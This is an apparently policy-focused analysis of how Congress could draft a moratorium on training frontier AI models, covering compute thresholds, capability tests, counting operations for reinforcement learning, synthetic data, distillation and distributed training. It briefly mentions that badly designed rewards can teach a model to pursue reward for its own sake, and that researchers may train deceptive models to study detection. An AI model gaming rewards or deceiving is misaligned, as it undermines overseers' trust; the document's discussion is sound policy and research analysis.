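The office closed on September 29, 1995, during a Republican drive to shrink the government. Critics had complained for years that it was slow, with some reports taking 18 months or more, and some Republicans thought it was biased, especially after it cast doubt on Reagan's missile defense plan. The main argument for closing it in 1995 was that GAO, CRS and the National Academies could do the same work. The House voted to move the office's functions to CRS with $15 million, but negotiators from the two chambers eliminated the office instead, and an attempt to save it in the Senate had failed 54 to 45, according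 to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995).

The complaint about speed was fair, but the duplication argument looks weaker in hindsight because Congress later cut the agencies that were supposed to take over. GAO lost nearly 35% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and it produced only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could bring the office back by funding it and reappointing the board. A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in October 2026, with Obernolte and Foster among the sponsors, would rename and modernize it. Individual members could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get an answer within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. That is fast enough to catch a drafting error such as a definition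 that confuses a total with a rate. But the bill specifies no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Zach Graves, a longtime advocate of reviving OTA, estimates that an equivalent office would cost close to $100 million a year today. Even if the next Congress paid for one, hiring would take time, so anyone drafting a moratorium in early 2027 would have to rely on GAO and borrowed experts.

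### Detail in the statute or discretion for an agency

A drafter who is unsure of the technical details can leave them to an agency, and the argument for doing so is that the details will change. Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a law that isn't updated will by default stop covering what its drafters intended. They complain that the final draft of S.B. 1047 allowed adjustments only for inflation. An agency can hire engineers, demand data from companies and change a number without needing 60 votes in the Senate.

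The argument for writing the detail into the statute is partly about trust. A secretary who disliked the moratorium could raise the threshold until it covered nothing, and a zealous one could lower it to catch university laboratories. Companies also need to know what is illegal before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run. And vague wording has become riskier since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* concludes that Congress must now legislate more specifically and will need better experts to do it. (The Constitution sets its own limits on how much Congress can hand over.)

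The statute should include the points that will probably still be true in five years, such as that a threshold is a total and that reinforcement learning counts as training, along with a starting number. Nobody knows what the right number will be in two years, so an agency should be able to change it within limits. Weil and colleagues suggest regular reviews, a designated updater with enough expertise, and a purpose clause confining changes to, say, the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. A drafter could add a numerical limit, such as no more than a tenfold change in a year without a vote of Congress.

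The bills in Congress handle this less carefully. The summaries of the Sanders-Casar bill mention no such limits on the secretary's yearly adjustments. Sanders and Casar propose an advisory board of AI experts, but it would advise the new agency, too late to help Congress choose the first number. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires a congressional vote on any new definition, which returns a technical question to the members who lacked advice to begin with. That bill would also have the Energy Secretary test systems first and recommend a permanent framework within 360 days, according to Congress.wiki. Testing first is a sensible way to learn, but a moratorium that waited for the results would allow another year of unrestricted training.

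### What the sponsors learned from earlier bills

Several lawmakers now writing AI bills have spent years on technology law, mostly on privacy and children's safety. Senator Ed Markey wrote the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 while in the House and has since tried to extend it with a bill called COPPA 2.0. Blumenthal wrote the Kids Online Safety Act with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The Senate passed it together with COPPA 2.0 by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on the package. In 2022 Trahan introduced bills to make websites summarize their terms of service and to let people have data brokers delete their records, but neither passed in that Congress. Obernolte has worked on legislation closer to the subject. In 2023 he co-sponsored a bill to give researchers access to shared computing for AI, which taught him something about chips, though the bill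 aimed to supply more computing rather than limit it.

Ignorance of technology doesn't explain all of these failures. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a House subcommittee took up children's safety bills in December 2025, the parties split over enforcement and over whether federal rules should displace state laws. Blumenthal has said that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media". A sponsor who has lost those fights knows where the next bill is likely to stall.

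Obernolte and Trahan used that sort of knowledge in 2026. As a single bill, their 269-page AI draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven of the pieces cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A bill that creates a cabinet department and new crimes could easily be sent to many committees too.

Experience with privacy law is less useful for drafting a ban on training. A parent can see that a website has asked a ten-year-old for her address and complain to a regulator with a screenshot, but a forbidden training run happens inside a data center and may never produce anything the public sees.

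## Choosing what to prohibit and writing the definition

A forbidden training run happens out of public view, so the offense has to be something that leaves a record. A statute can define the offense by computation (how many operations the training used), by capability (what the model can do) or by activity (what people did with AI, such as using it to build better AI). The Sanders-Casar bill defines its pause by computation and its permanent ban by capability. Casar also wants to stop AI from improving itself, which would mean prohibiting an activity.

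### A limit on computation

A clause of this kind can be short:

> No person shall train an AI model if the training brings the model's cumulative training operations to 10^25 or more. "Cumulative training operations" means all integer and floating-point operations that any person has performed to set or change the model's weights, or to generate data for that purpose.

A regulator would have to prove who ran the training, that it used at least 10^25 operations in total, and that the developer had whatever state of mind the penalty clause requires. It would not need testimony that the model was dangerous. The evidence would be the model's size, the amount of training data and the chip logs, which can be checked against each other.

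Developers can nearly always tell in advance whether they will exceed a legal limit on training compute, because they have to reserve the chips and budget for the run. But compute measures danger only indirectly, and the limit becomes less effective over time as better training methods produce the same capabilities with less compute.

### A limit on capability

A capability clause needs a test, or it forbids nothing that anyone can check:

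> No person shall train an AI model that exceeds the permitted score on any test in Schedule 1, when tested as the Schedule directs.

Schedule 1 might include breaking into a simulated company network. The regulator would have to prove that the model exceeded the score and that the test was sound. Scores depend heavily on test conditions, since a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its hundredth, or with better software tools. The Schedule would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed.

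A developer can't test what a model can do until the model exists. It can forecast how much a larger training run will reduce the model's error on its training task, but that forecast doesn't show whether the model will be able to break into a network. An honest company could therefore commit the offense and discover it only when it tests the model afterward.

A drafter can mostly fix this by making it an offense to carry on after a failed test:

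> A developer shall run the Schedule 1 tests each time a model's cumulative training operations rise by a quarter, and shall stop training if the model exceeds a permitted score.

That means about ten rounds of testing between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The developer can tell from the results whether it is complying, and the regulator has to prove only that the developer skipped a test or ignored a result. A model could still gain a forbidden ability between two tests, but the developer would not be criminally liable for failing to predict it.

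The bills in Congress are less specific. The Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence refers to human performance across "most domains" but doesn't list the domains or specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines the same term partly by long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket, so a system could meet one bill's definition but not the other's.

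Everyday usage won't settle the meaning either. In his September speech to the UN, Trump announced that federal documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams. If agencies do this, they will use almost the same term for spam filters and for the systems Sanders wants to ban.

Some drafters base the definition on potential harm instead. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. CSIS found similar thresholds, 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion, in all the current state bills it compared. Even with numerical thresholds, deciding whether a risk is foreseeable and material takes judgment, and two competent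 experts could disagree about the same model. That makes the definition a poor basis for a prison sentence, though it is tolerable in a law that requires companies to assess risks and write safety plans.

### A limit on an activity

An activity clause forbids a way of working, whatever the size of the run or the ability of the resulting model:

> No person shall use an AI system to change the training code, training data or design of a model above 10^24 operations unless a named employee has reviewed and approved each change.

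The regulator could prove a violation from the company's own records of who or what made each change and who approved it. An engineer would also know at the time whether a person had approved the change. A company could get around the clause by having one employee approve 400 changes in a morning, so the clause would need a limit on approvals per person or a standard for what counts as a review. Without the exception for approved changes, the clause would ban a coding assistant from fixing a typo in a training script.

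The Sanders-Casar bill approaches self-improvement differently. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any of six "precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. News accounts disagreed about whether these characteristics were forbidden or just warning signs, but the bill text quoted in Reason's critical essay *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) shows that they are forbidden.

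This is a capability limit, although the sponsors describe it as a ban on an activity. A company that owned such a system would break the law even if it used the system only to prepare tax returns, and someone who had downloaded one might too. The sponsors also said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason draws the natural conclusion that the bill would outlaw models the leading laboratories already have.

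"Greatly accelerate" is even harder to apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's use in research. Reason notes that people could argue over whether a doubling is "great", and a company's lawyers would argue that it isn't.

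Casar now wants a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. A skinny bill would be much easier to comply with if it banned using AI for unsupervised research but allowed AI that is capable of it.

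### The objection to banning an outcome

Lawyers who have worked for technology companies tend to dislike a law whose only provision is "do not build superintelligence". A company's in-house counsel will look for what the law permits, and every step towards the forbidden system is legal until the system exists. Counsel can therefore approve each step in good conscience, and the prosecutor has no case until the company has built what the law was meant to prevent. If the drafter extends the ban to everything that "could lead to" superintelligence, it also covers products on sale today.

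Criminal law often punishes outcomes without listing every way to cause them, as homicide law does, and the Sanders-Casar penalties also cover attempts and recklessness. But a jury can recognize a death, and it may not be able to recognize the outcome that an AI ban prohibits. Proving an attempt usually requires proving that the defendant intended the outcome, and a company can reply that it was only building a better coding assistant.

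Another reply is that uncertainty is useful, because executives who face 20 years in prison will stay well away from an unclear line. Some would. The cautious ones would stop harmless work as well, while the bold ones, who are the reason for having the law, would get an aggressive legal opinion and carry on. (Courts can also strike down a criminal law for vagueness.)

People who want a halt also point to nuclear weapons. Governments slowed their spread by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium rather than by perfecting the definition of a bomb. These materials are hard to obtain unnoticed, and governments backed the controls with sanctions and sometimes force. This is a good argument for a strict law with a wide margin of safety, but it favors limiting the inputs to training. The nearest equivalent of fissile material in AI is a large number of chips running for a long time, which a limit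 on computing operations would control.

Drafters can still name superintelligence in the purpose clause to guide whoever updates the thresholds. Any offense punishable by prison should be something people can recognize while they are doing it, which usually means exceeding a set number of operations or continuing after a failed test.

### How to count operations

For an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

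training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the weights. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model learns from. For each token the model processes, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

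6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The run is more than three times a limit of 10^25 and well under a limit of 10^26. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and which anyone has been able to download since 2024. An inspector can also check the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. At 5 × 10^14 operations a second each, 16,000 H100 chips would need about 52 days for the run in the example. A company that claimed a tenth of the total would account for only about 5 of those days, and would have to explain what the chips did for the other 47.

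The formula omits the arithmetic that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. It also omits the calculations that many developers repeat to save memory instead of storing the results. If a developer repeats the whole first pass, the 6 becomes an 8. A run of 8 × 10^24 operations by the formula would then be almost 1.1 × 10^25 by the chip logs, which is over a limit of 10^25. The statute should count the operations that the chips perform and allow the formula as an estimate, but the logs should prevail where the two disagree.

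### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. For these models, the formula should include only the parameters used per token, called "active" parameters. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above a 10^25 threshold. A statute can avoid this error by counting the operations performed or, if it includes the formula, by specifying active parameters.

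### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts, generating them takes 4 × 10^24 operations and learning from all of them takes another 1.2 × 10^25. The total for this stage is 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold even without counting pre-training.

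Developers often discard most of the attempts. If this developer used only a tenth of them for learning, learning would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations and generation would account for more than three-quarters of the total. A clause that counted only the operations that adjust weights would therefore miss most of the run's operations, so the model wording above also counts those used "to generate data for that purpose".

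Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, raises the same issue on a larger scale. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, which takes 10^25 operations, and a developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the smaller model takes only 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of a 10^25 limit, but the total exceeds the limit if the rule also counts the operations used to write the data.

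The inclusive rule is better for a moratorium but is hard to apply in some cases. If five small models are trained on the same synthetic text, the compute used to generate it should probably count in full toward each model's total, because otherwise a company could shrink each model's share by training more models. For text that a developer finds on the public web, nobody can say how much compute went into it. A sensible rule would count the compute used for data that the developer or its affiliates generated, or paid someone to generate, and exclude data that was already public.

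### Later modifications

A limit that applied to each training run separately would be easy to get around. A company could train a model to 8 × 10^24 operations, stop, call the next 8 × 10^24 an update, and repeat. The statute therefore has to count all training operations over a model's lifetime, whoever performs them. If a developer merges two models, the statute should add their totals.

Strict accumulation has an unwelcome effect on small users, because any further training of a model already over the threshold is a violation. A hospital that fine-tuned the 400-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of medical notes would use 2.4 × 10^20 operations, one part in 150,000 of the original run, but would commit the same offense as a laboratory that doubled the model's training.

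Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. That fraction would be far too high for a moratorium. A third of 3.6 × 10^25 is 1.2 × 10^25, so the exception would be larger than the limit. An allowance of 1%, counted cumulatively, would let the hospital proceed but block a serious reinforcement learning run. It would still permit 3.6 × 10^23 operations of modification to the most capable models without oversight, which is more than some people would accept.

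### How existing rules count

The FRONTIER Act and California's S.B. 53 define their compute thresholds in nearly the same words. Both set the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. CSIS points out that the EU can also designate a model below the threshold if it poses a systemic risk, so a developer there can't be sure of avoiding the rules by staying under it.

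| Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | California S.B. 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Integer arithmetic | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count, if before release |
| Synthetic data generation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
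| Who is covered before the line is crossed | A developer that has "initiated the training" | A developer that has started and intends to cross | A developer that knows it will cross |
| Who can move the line | The Commerce Department, upwards only | The legislature | The European Commission |

None of these rules forbids training, so their drafters could leave flaws in the definitions that anyone copying them into a moratorium would have to fix. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, for example, the count of training operations includes any "substantial modification" of an earlier model. But the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a *frontier* model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, and releasing weights takes no training operations. The definition is also circular, because a model is a frontier model only if its count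 is high enough, and the count depends on a term that applies only to frontier models.

The same text cites the threshold as "subsection (l)", although the definitions are numbered rather than lettered. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but in a criminal case the defense could legitimately raise the error.

The word "foundation" creates a less obvious gap. The FRONTIER Act and S.B. 53 both cover only foundation models, which learn from broad data and suit many tasks. A huge model trained only on genetic sequences might fall outside the definition, however many operations its training took. A drafter may want that, since it exempts some medical research, but some of these models could be dangerous in ways that chatbots are not. A moratorium should either drop the word or include narrow models in named fields.

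### Affiliates and size tests

A company can try to avoid a limit by dividing the training among subsidiaries. If the statute counts operations per model, as it should, this doesn't lower the count as long as the subsidiaries all train the same weights. But the company could still claim that no single entity "trained" the model, so the ban should cover anyone who trains a model, directs the training or knowingly pays for it.

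The definition of an affiliate needs care too. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns its subsidiary directly. Adding "directly or" before that phrase would fix this.

The FRONTIER Act counts a company's affiliates together only when measuring its size. A "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large frontier developer", the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Size tests make sense for audits and safety plans, which are expensive for small firms. In a moratorium, they would exempt a start-up that had raised $3 billion from investors but had no revenue, leaving it free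 to train any model.

### Research exemptions

Universities will ask for an exemption, but very few need one, because most academic research uses a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. Exempting universities by name might mainly benefit a company that gave a university its chips and described the training run as a collaboration.

Exempting types of work is safer than exempting types of institution. Safety researchers mostly need to inspect, test and slightly alter existing models. Inspecting and testing don't change the weights, so a ban on training already permits them. The statute could allow alterations as registered experiments up to the 1% limit, provided nobody deploys the result. Researchers who want to train a deceptive model above the line, to learn how to detect deception, would need individual permission. This will annoy them and some of the work will suffer, but a general exemption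 for "safety research" would depend on the researcher's own description of what the run was for.

### When the offense begins

The law could apply when a company plans a training run, starts it, or exceeds the compute limit. Exceeding the limit is the easiest to prove, because it depends only on the total number of operations, but it comes late. If a cluster reaches 10^25 operations in nine days, an inspector who learned of the run on its first morning would have little more than a week to stop it.

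Prohibiting plans for a training run would allow earlier enforcement but cover too much. Engineers sketch runs that nobody ever funds, and companies will reasonably want to plan for the end of the moratorium. It would be better to prohibit starting a run with the intention of exceeding the limit. California's law covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computation to cross its threshold. The FRONTIER Act leaves out those words and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so it's unclear whether a company halfway through its first big run is a frontier developer.

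Prosecutors would prove intention from the budget, the chip reservation and the planned number of tokens. They would find that much easier if the developer had already had to write those figures down. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from the institute where Scher works, criticizes that bill for requiring no disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. A moratorium could require notice before any run that the developer expects to exceed 10^24 operations:

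> No person shall begin a training run that the person expects to bring a model to 10^24 cumulative training operations without first filing the run's planned total with the regulator. No person shall begin a run with a planned total of 10^25 or more, or continue any run past 10^25.

A false filing would itself be an offense, so the regulator could prosecute it even if the training run never reached the limit. A company that honestly misjudged its total would have to stop at the limit but would not have committed a crime by starting.

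### How many models are over the line

Developers publish few figures on training compute, so any count is an estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, had counted more than 20 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by January 2025 and more than 30 by June. By December 2026 there would be about 60 if developers kept adding ten every six months, or about 100 if the total kept growing by half every six months.

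Fewer models are above 10^26, and their number is harder to estimate. Outside estimates suggest that the first model above 10^25 was GPT-4, in March 2023, and the first above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If the count above 10^26 keeps trailing the count above 10^25 by about two years, roughly 20 models are above 10^26 now. The true number could easily be half or twice that, because companies don't announce every model and the leading ones have some they haven't released.

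### What a ban on fine-tuning would do to products in use

These counts matter mainly because the Sanders-Casar pause covers changes to existing models as well as new training runs. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would freeze the weights of perhaps 60 to 100 models, including some from 2024 that are now far behind the best, while a threshold of 10^26 would freeze about 20.

The owner of a frozen chatbot could still change anything outside the weights, such as its standing instructions and the documents it searches, and the chatbot could still look up the news with a search engine. But errors that only retraining can correct would remain. Businesses that pay to adapt a model to their own records would have to keep the version they had or move to a smaller model.

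Many of those businesses leave the original weights unchanged. They train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which runs alongside the model and may be less than 1% of its size. The sponsors' verbs leave it unclear whether training an adapter "modifies" the covered system. If it does, thousands of ordinary companies would be breaking the law on the first day. But excluding adapters would let a laboratory put its next reinforcement learning run into a very large one. Counting the adapter's training towards the model's total, and then applying the 1% allowance, would treat the laboratory differently from the ordinary companies without anyone having to decide what "modify" means.

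## Training that a fixed threshold would miss

A statutory compute limit can fail to hold capability down even if every operation is counted correctly, because developers can improve models in several ways without exceeding it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. The company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June.

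Those totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, the number of models above 10^26 is now more likely to be closer to 10 than to 40.

### Better training methods

Algorithmic progress means better methods that let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Researchers often describe it with "effective compute", which Epoch AI defines as the operations performed multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A compute threshold is based only on the number of operations.

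If the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 (10^26 ÷ 3²) in two years. About five weeks later, a company could legally train it under a limit of 10^25.

The rate is uncertain. An influential 2024 estimate put the gain in efficiency at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

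They then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

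| Yearly fall in operations needed | What a 10^26 model needs after one year | After two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 years |
| 2.8-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold (the example above) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 8-fold (if AI doubled the pace of the 2024 estimate) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 years |

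The last row is hypothetical, and the two measured rates are averages that end in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, and the largest models in their experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, infers algorithmic progress from test scores. Its main estimate assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and it leaves a direct test of this to later work. So the rate at today's frontier could be well outside the range of 2.1 to 2.8.

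The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule. If it fell 2.5-fold a year, a limit of 10^25 would become 1.6 × 10^24 after two years. But 100 H100 chips, which cost about $3 million in 2025, can do that much computation in a year, so the law would by then cover many small companies and some universities. A fixed schedule would also be wrong whenever the pace of progress changed, which is a reason to let an agency adjust it within limits. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department only raise its threshold, but catching this training would require lowering it.

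### Falling prices and falling loss

Two widely quoted figures from 2026 are easily mistaken for rates of algorithmic progress. The first is Epoch AI's finding that AI gets 13 times cheaper every year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

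This is the price of running a finished model. It can fall because chips improve, because competition lowers profit margins, or because a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, which adds training operations. The rate of decline varies with the task, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics, and it slows from 75-fold when a score is first reached to under 5-fold two years later. A drafter who used 13 as the annual rate in the worked example would conclude that a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will need only 6 × 10^23 in two years, and might set the limit far too low.

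The second figure comes from METR's analysis of the pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

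Loss also falls when a company uses more computation, so this does not mean training methods are improving seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and in smaller part to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump came partly from a backlog of research, and the faster pace may not last.

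OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. A loss limit would appeal to drafters because it would catch a run that used a better training method, however few operations the run took. But loss figures are hard to compare between companies that use different data and split text into tokens differently. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft could publish a comparable figure only because it splits text as OpenAI does and had permission to use the same test text. A regulator could keep its own test text secret, though developers would still have a reason to train for the score.

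### Post-training and longer answers

The more basic problem with a loss limit is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). His figures, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show the size of the effect. The score in these figures is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many tests.

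| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. A moratorium on pre-training alone would have the same flaw. Kaplan also warns that it would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue reward for its own sake or misbehave in other ways.

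A lifetime total that includes post-training still leaves two gaps. A model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to pre-train can undergo another 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning before it reaches 10^25, and a 1% allowance for modifying larger models might be enough to add a dangerous ability. Companies rarely publish how many operations their reinforcement learning takes, so outsiders can't tell how much a developer could do within the 1%. Testing capabilities after each substantial modification would address this better than lowering the percentage, but hospitals and other small users would need someone to run the tests for them.

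A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it use more computation on each request. The model may write out thousands of words of reasoning before answering, or make many attempts and choose the best. This isn't training, because it doesn't change the weights. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, at a much higher cost per answer. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, though a fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch AI could not separate the effect of longer answers from that of reinforcement learning, which companies expanded at about the same time.

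Extra spending on answers probably doesn't fully explain recent progress. Redwood Research found that the length of task AI could complete kept doubling about every three months even with the expensive attempts excluded. But the supply of computing for long answers is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold over a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

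A moratorium could cap the number of operations a company uses on one task. That would hinder a mathematician working on a long proof as much as someone doing something dangerous, and enforcing it would mean deciding where one task ends and the next begins. It would be better to leave ordinary use alone and require developers to run their capability tests with large computing budgets, so that the results reflect what a determined user could get from the model. Those tests can be expensive, and a budget that looks large this year may look small next year.

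### Distillation

Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student learns from good answers, sometimes with the reasoning written out, and so avoids much of the trial and error that produced them. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^23 operations and training on it takes 1.8 × 10^22. Together, these steps use about 2% of a 10^25-operation limit on the student, although training the teacher may have taken 10^26 operations.

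On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters's November article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

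Nobody has published a good measurement that would settle this. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card in 2025 were a year or less behind the frontier, but that short lag reflects better training methods as well as distillation.

Counting the operations used to generate purchased training data helps, but the buyer usually doesn't know how large the seller's model is. The statute could presume a fixed number of operations per purchased token, but that would be unfair to people who buy data generated by small models. If the statute also counted the operations used to train the seller's model, almost every model trained on a frontier model's output would exceed the limit immediately, including a small model a bank trained to sort complaints.

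It seems more practical to require companies that sell access to frontier models to verify the identity of very large customers and refuse to supply text for training general-purpose models above, say, 10^24 operations. Legitimate customers would face closer scrutiny, and the rule would not cover models that people have already downloaded. It also may not stop a company abroad. For a temporary moratorium, though, distillation is less alarming than it first looks, because it mostly spreads existing abilities rather than advancing the frontier.

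### Training spread over several sites

Developers can split a single training run across several data centers by putting a copy of the model in each, training each copy on different data and combining the changes at intervals. The difficulty is moving those changes between sites fast enough, but newer methods reduce how often the sites need to exchange them.

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the standard formula, that took 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of a 10^25 limit. Two years later, distributed training can reach at least that scale, and the maximum may be higher because large companies can connect their own data centers with much faster links.

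If the law counts operations per model, splitting a run across buildings doesn't change the total. A split run can evade the law when the limit, or the duty to report, applies to each building separately. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would need about 40 years to perform 10^25 operations, so it couldn't realistically reach the limit by itself, but a rule of this kind still needs a total for each owner and each model.

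Cloud companies could report each customer's rentals across all their sites, and the regulator could combine reports from different companies. The government would then hold rental records for many customers who are nowhere near the limit. The statute should also specify who is liable when hundreds of volunteers each lend a computer to a training run. Making the organizer liable, and volunteers only if they know the run is illegal, would avoid prosecuting people who took part unwittingly.

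### Research done by AI systems

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of improving AI, so algorithmic progress may speed up even if no training run gets bigger. The best measurement of this is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the analysis of what might slow the process down, so the published evidence is incomplete.

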